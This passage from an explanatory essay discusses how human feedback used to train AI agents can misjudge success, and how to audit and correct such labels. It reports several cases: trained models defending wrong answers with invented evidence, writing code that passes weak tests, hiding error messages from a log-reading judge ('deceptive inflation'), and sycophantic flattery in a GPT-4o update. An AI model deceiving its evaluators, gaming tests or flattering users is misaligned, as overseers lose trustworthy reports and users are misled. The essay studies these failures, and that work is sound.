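The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, they were more likely to defend a wrong answer with selected or invented evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran. The judges, who had little time, knew what counted as correct but failed to see that the answer wasn't, so this is evidence about misjudged behavior rather than misread intent. It still shows that training can make labels from real people less accurate, which an audit of the original model wouldn't predict.

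### Judges who see only part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the judge can't see everything the agent does. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of an episode and $o(\tau)$ the part of it that the judge observes. The judge forms a belief $B$ about what happened and scores the episode by the value they expect:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

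If what the judge observes depends only on what happened, standard training with unlimited comparisons favors the behavior with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the agent learns to do what looks best to the judge.

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to install software and a judge reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. When the log shows no message, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried it, failed and hid the error. If the judge rarely suspects a hidden error, the agent learns to hide them. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the judge finds tedious to read. If the judge is too suspicious when a message is missing, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

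Lang and colleagues call these two results deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that whenever training produces an agent that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best, at least one of the two has occurred. The core of the proof is short. Let $J$ be an agent's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the judge's eyes, and $\bar E^{+}$ and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amounts by which the judge overestimates and underestimates its episodes. Then

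$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

The trained agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best agent, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the trained agent. The judge therefore overestimates the trained agent more or underestimates it less.

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge knows what counts as good but misses part of what happened. Subtracting true success from judged success also works when the judge sees everything except the instructor's goal. The judge's score is then the average of $S(\tau, g)$ over the goals they consider possible. In the mug example, the gap is zero for handing the mug over and 0.2 for putting it on the far table. By their definition, choosing the far table is deceptive inflation, even though the agent hid nothing. An agent could also overjustify about goals. If judges were quick to assume that it had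 misunderstood, it might learn to ask instructors to confirm obvious things so that the answer would appear in the recording.

A developer who knew exactly how the judge formed beliefs could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be hidden. The developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the judge would mind that setting, because the judge never knows when the agent has used it. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and show that it can be so large that a harmful reward function still fits all the feedback. Misread goals create the same kind of ambiguity when two instructors who want different things leave identical recordings.

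### The best reply: agents that instructors preferred

Developers can respond that in the Playhouse, people who instructed an agent live, and so knew what they wanted, rated it higher after it was trained on other people's labels. The labels were therefore useful for training, whatever flaws the three premises have.

This success is strong evidence that third-party labels can be useful. Training probably worked so well in part because most Playhouse requests had one obvious reading. The team also kept training the agent to imitate human players while it learned from the reward. That probably discouraged odd behaviors that raters had never seen, which limits how far an agent can exploit a misreading.

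Fresh labels also helped when the team trained an agent to build towers in two rounds. The team collected 55,000 episodes with an imitation-trained agent, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. It then repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes from the new agent. The agent improved each round, and after the second it scored higher than human players on a special test, though annotators rather than setters gave those scores. New labels let raters penalize bad habits the agent has just acquired, but they don't help if raters misread the request, because the new raters will approve the habit too.

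The team says the reward model is useful only for behavior close to the agent's current behavior, and that developers must collect more annotations as training continues. The Playhouse result therefore supports moderate training, with regular relabeling, on requests that most people understand the same way. It doesn't show that a developer could keep optimizing against a fixed reward model.

It also gives little evidence of whether such training teaches an agent to ask questions when it should. The improvement was much larger on tasks that involved moving around and handling objects than on tasks that required speaking. The team doesn't explain the difference, but an agent that practices with a recorded instructor can't find out when a question would have helped.

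## Ways to make labels track the instructor's intent

The simplest way to stop judges from misreading the instructor's intent is to have the instructor judge whether the agent succeeded. Where this is impractical, a developer can give outside judges better evidence about the goal, or measure how often they misjudge it.

### Feedback from the person who asked

Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, trained an agent on instructors' own feedback. They used CerealBar, a game in which two players collect matching sets of cards in a shared 3D world. The instructor typed instructions and could press a button for good or bad at any time while the agent followed them.

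The researchers assumed a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and matched each press to the action then on screen. An action scored +1 or −1 depending on which button the person had pressed more often. Only 63.1% of actions got a score this way, so an unscored action usually took the score of the next scored one, up to eight actions ahead, which raised coverage to 82.2%. In a manual check of 100 instructions, about 7% of the scores were wrong.

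Over eleven rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Suhr and Artzi attribute about a fifth of this gain to people learning how to instruct the agent. When they tested the first and last agents side by side at the end, the first scored 70.4%, up from 66.7%, and the last scored 83.6%.

These accuracy figures come from third-party crowd workers, who watched samples of the agent's behavior afterwards and decided whether it had followed the instruction. The instructors also reported more success, agreeing that the agent had completed all its tasks after 59.8% of games, up from 27.7%.

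The experiment cost $15,944 for 46,573 instructions, or about 34 cents each. Instructors also have to put up with a bad agent while it learns, which paid players will do but customers may not. In a second experiment, one agent started with about a quarter of the usual demonstrations, and people rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

Instructors can also label a recording afterwards, so that labeling doesn't interrupt them. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), people posed for a robot photographer and then rated each of its actions on video for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. The delay before labeling affected how difficult they found the labeling. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people who had interacted with a simulated robot formed different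 opinions of it from people who only watched recordings. That supports asking participants, but it doesn't show how often participants and observers would disagree about whether a task succeeded.

### When instructors are pleased too soon

An instructor who knows the goal can still reward an agent for being agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

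OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it behaved slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update based on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

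In this case, outsiders noticed a problem that first-party approval had not revealed. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. A thumbs-up also measures endorsement more than success at the intended goal. Asking "Did it do what you asked?" might reduce the effect of flattery on the ratings, but it wouldn't help an instructor who can't yet see that something has gone wrong.

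Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied that problem with AI shopping assistants. They trained one assistant on feedback given right after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. They recruited 200 people and gave them product requirements, such as 8K resolution for a television. Participants questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

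| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

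Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about the product, and the assistant can make the product sound better than it is. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so exaggerating brings no reward. However, the training feedback came from a language model instead of real customers, and the assistants were small models.

Hindsight corrects $\hat\tau$, the instructor's view of what happened, but an outside judge who has misread the requirement will still apply the wrong requirement. Waiting for real consequences is also slow, and simulating them works only if the simulator predicts them reasonably well.

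### Writing down the goal before the agent acts

Instructors can record what they want before they see the result. For the mug, the note might read "within arm's reach of my chair, and tell me if the tea has gone cold." An outside judge then doesn't have to guess, and the instructor can't change the standard unnoticed after the agent has finished. If the developer wants to test how an agent handles incomplete requests, the note should be shown to the judge but not the agent.

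Written criteria make judging more consistent. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalized phone agents, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. This agreement does not establish whether the criteria capture everything a user wanted.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with real instructors in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built a tool that writes research reports and interviewed 21 computer science researchers, who brought their own questions. Before writing, the tool proposed ways to tailor the report, and the researchers approved, edited or rejected them.

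Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, which included the tool's profiles of them, its proposals and how it carried out the proposals. But some people who approved a plan were still disappointed with the result. The most common complaints about the reports were that the content was too vague (38.0%) or that the participant wanted a different format (25.3%), which few people think to specify in advance.

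Participants also based their approval partly on what they thought the tool could do. One skipped complex proposals until the tool seemed to have understood the basics. A recorded goal can therefore be more modest than what the instructor wanted. Reviewing the proposals took about five minutes per question, which is reasonable for a research report but far too long for a simple task like moving a mug.

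### Agents that ask first

An agent can help labels track the instructor's intent by asking about whatever the request leaves open. The answer helps the agent and goes into the record, where an outside judge can use it. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to agents' questions would raise success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is incomplete and by 8.1 when context is incomplete. For incomplete constraints, such as a limit on what the agent may change, the estimated gain in completion is only 1.2 points, though compliance with the constraints would rise by 4.5.

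These gains depend on the agent asking the right question. Li and colleagues found in *PersonaCUABench* that only 24% of agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question didn't raise completion on users' own requests (0.434 without the rule, 0.421 with it). Showing it the user's profile didn't recover the loss either.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask questions either did so on every query or asked vague ones. They propose training models with a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

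$$\ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{conversation without it}).$$

A second reward teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark which queries are ambiguous. Both rewards need information that developers usually lack for real requests, namely the right answer and whether the wording was ambiguous. If outsiders supply the ambiguity labels, the agent will learn to overlook the kinds of ambiguity they missed.

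Asking isn't always worthwhile. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent's best guess is right with probability $q$, a question costs the instructor $c$, and correcting a wrong guess later costs $k$. Acting is worth $1-(1-q)k$ on average and asking is worth $1-c$, so the agent should ask only if

$$c < (1-q)k.$$

With $q = 0.6$ and an irreversible mistake ($k = 1$), a question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.4. If the instructor can fix the mistake by saying "closer, please", at a cost of 0.2, the question has to cost less than 0.08. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that makes this kind of comparison. When users could correct the agent afterwards, it often inferred that asking was no better than acting. For labeling, a correction is nearly as informative as an answer, if the recording is long enough to include it.

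It also matters when an agent asks questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. The models in that study ranged from asking too much, in 52% of sessions, to never asking. Balepur and colleagues surveyed users of report tools, who disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every query. These users found it easier to choose from a list of proposals.

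### Giving judges more of the context

When nobody can ask the instructor, judges can still be given the earlier conversation, a view from the instructor's position, or a description of the instructor. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested the use of personal details in judging answers to questions people put to chatbots. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Language models invented such details for 1,881 questions, and judges compared pairs of answers with or without seeing the details.

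With the added context, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and by about 3 to 5 among people. The context sometimes changed which of two models was rated higher, and judges relied less on surface features such as style. But the details were synthetic, and judges who all imagine the same person should agree more even if that person is unlike anyone who asked the question.

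Balepur and colleagues tested four model judges against the verdicts of real users. They gave the judges the same context the participants had, including their chosen papers, along with six examples, and asked whether the person would be satisfied with a given output. None did better than always giving the more common answer, which would be right about two-thirds of the time because the test paired each disliked output with two liked ones. Better prompts or specially trained judges might succeed, and satisfaction is harder to infer than success on a clear task. Still, the result is discouraging, and it is the most direct evidence here on whether background information lets a model predict a particular person's verdict.

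Telling a judge the goal is more promising. In *GAUGE*, one model judge was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the booking or shopping system as well as the conversation, while another received only the conversation. Among conversations that the first judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. The first judge's ratings separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.73, while the second's did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The first judge was also instructed to assess whether the agent had resolved the task, and the second to assess how the conversation felt, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

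Giving judges more context means they have more to read and the instructor has less privacy. Developers should also mark anything in that context the instructor didn't know, such as a log entry about cold tea, because judges find it hard to ignore such information.

### Letting judges record doubt

Forcing judges to answer yes or no hides how they dealt with uncertainty. Suppose 40% of judges think a mug three metres away clearly counts as a success, and the other 60% think either verdict is reasonable. If the undecided judges toss a coin, about 70% of labels will be success. If they mark failure to be cautious, only 40% will be, even though the judges' opinions are the same in both cases.

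Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "Maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of whether comments were toxic. Choosing a judge the usual way, by checking models against people's forced choices, led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen with their method, because people and models had resolved the ambiguous cases differently. A judge deciding whether an agent's result counts as "near me" faces the same kind of forced choice, though this experiment tested toxicity ratings rather than task success.

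A more informative label lists the plausible readings with a probability for each. The developer can then calculate

$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{g} P(g \mid u, c)\, S(\hat\tau, g).$$

For the judge who gave "in my part of the room" a probability of 57%, the mug on the far table scores 0.57 and a mug in the instructor's hand scores 1. The developer should keep the separate probabilities, because they can be used to score behaviors that the judge never saw. They would also help in the earlier example, where a reward model learned not to ask questions. If judges record their reading and score each behavior under it, the developer can average those scores, and asking would rank first.

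Such probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right. Instructors should accept about 70% of the episodes that judges score at 0.7, and confirming this requires the instructors' own verdicts. Model judges may also underuse the option to express doubt. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessing which of two conversations a user would prefer answered "About the same" in 22% of ratings, while two model judges called a tie in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs.

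"Ambiguous" labels cost money if someone has to resolve them, so it makes sense to spend the available first-party verdicts on these cases first.

### Choosing judges who resemble the instructor

Expert judges should help when an outsider would misunderstand the subject, as with programming or medical requests. But the search studies gave mixed results, and an expert may still not know what a particular instructor wanted.

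For everyday requests, sharing the instructor's circumstances may matter more. In the earlier model of projection, raising the correlation $\rho$ between judge and instructor from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the expected squared error by two-thirds. So if most of a robot's owners have trouble walking, some of its judges should too. Asking other judges to imagine having trouble walking is a poor substitute, because perspective taking helped little in experiments. But matched judges are harder to recruit, and a panel of similar people may share the same wrong assumptions.

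### Auditing outside labels

A developer who can't ask every instructor can ask some of them. This shows how common misreadings are, though it doesn't prevent them. Suppose outside judges have labeled 10,000 episodes and marked 60% as successes. The developer picks 400 of the episodes at random and gets the instructors' own verdicts.

| | Instructor says success | Instructor says failure |
|---|---|---|
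| Judge marked success | 180 | 60 |
| Judge marked failure | 20 | 140 |

The judges' sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real successes that they mark as successes, here $180/200 = 0.9$. Their specificity $q_0$ is the share of real failures that they mark as failures, here $140/200 = 0.7$. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the earlier formula for an agent's expected score becomes

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

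Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.6 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.5.$$

The agent's true success rate is about 50%, not 60%. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged set and the audited sample. Here it runs from about 43% to 57%.

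With a random sample like this one, the developer could average the 400 first-party verdicts, which also gives 50%, with a smaller margin of error. A method called PPI++ improves on this by starting with the instructors' average and adjusting it if the judges were more or less generous on the audited episodes than on the full set.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
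| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | about ±6.5 points |
| Average of the 400 instructors' verdicts | 50% | about ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | about ±3.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the mix of successes and failures differs between the audited episodes and the ones the developer wants to measure. If judges mark 72% of a new agent's episodes as successes, the same error rates give a corrected figure of 70%, without any new verdicts from instructors. This works only if the judges make mistakes at the same rates for both agents.

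Misread intent can easily break that condition. In the earlier example, judges were always right about agents that handed the mug over, so an audit of those agents would find a sensitivity and specificity of 1. A correction based on that audit would not change the results for an agent that leaves the mug on the far table. Its reported success rate would stay at 89%, even though only 69% of instructors were satisfied.

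Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology exam questions. One judge's value of $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by this number, so a value of 0.09 magnifies small errors about elevenfold. In one comparison, sharing error rates between two models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them. For an agent in training, that means repeating the audit as its behavior changes.

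The instructors' verdicts need checking too. People who answer a request for feedback may be the ones whose requests were clearest, which would make the judges look more accurate than they are. Instructors also miss things. The search askers reversed nearly half of a selected set of their own verdicts. Rechecking disagreements would catch some of these mistakes, but the developer should also recheck some episodes where judge and instructor agreed, since both may have missed the same fault.

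Correcting the average doesn't fix the individual labels used for training. In the 10,000 episodes above, judges wrongly marked about 1,500 failures as successes and 500 successes as failures. A reward model trained on the judges' labels will still learn from these incorrect ones. The developer could replace every "success" with 0.75 and every "failure" with 0.125, the chances that the instructor would call an episode with that label a success. The average would then be right, but a clear delivery into the instructor's hand would get the same 0.75 as a doubtful one on the far table.

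To improve the training labels, the developer has to find which requests and behaviors the errors come from. If most of the 60 wrongly accepted episodes in the audit involve "near me", the developer can send other "near me" episodes back to their instructors, or have judges relabel them using the instructors' answers.
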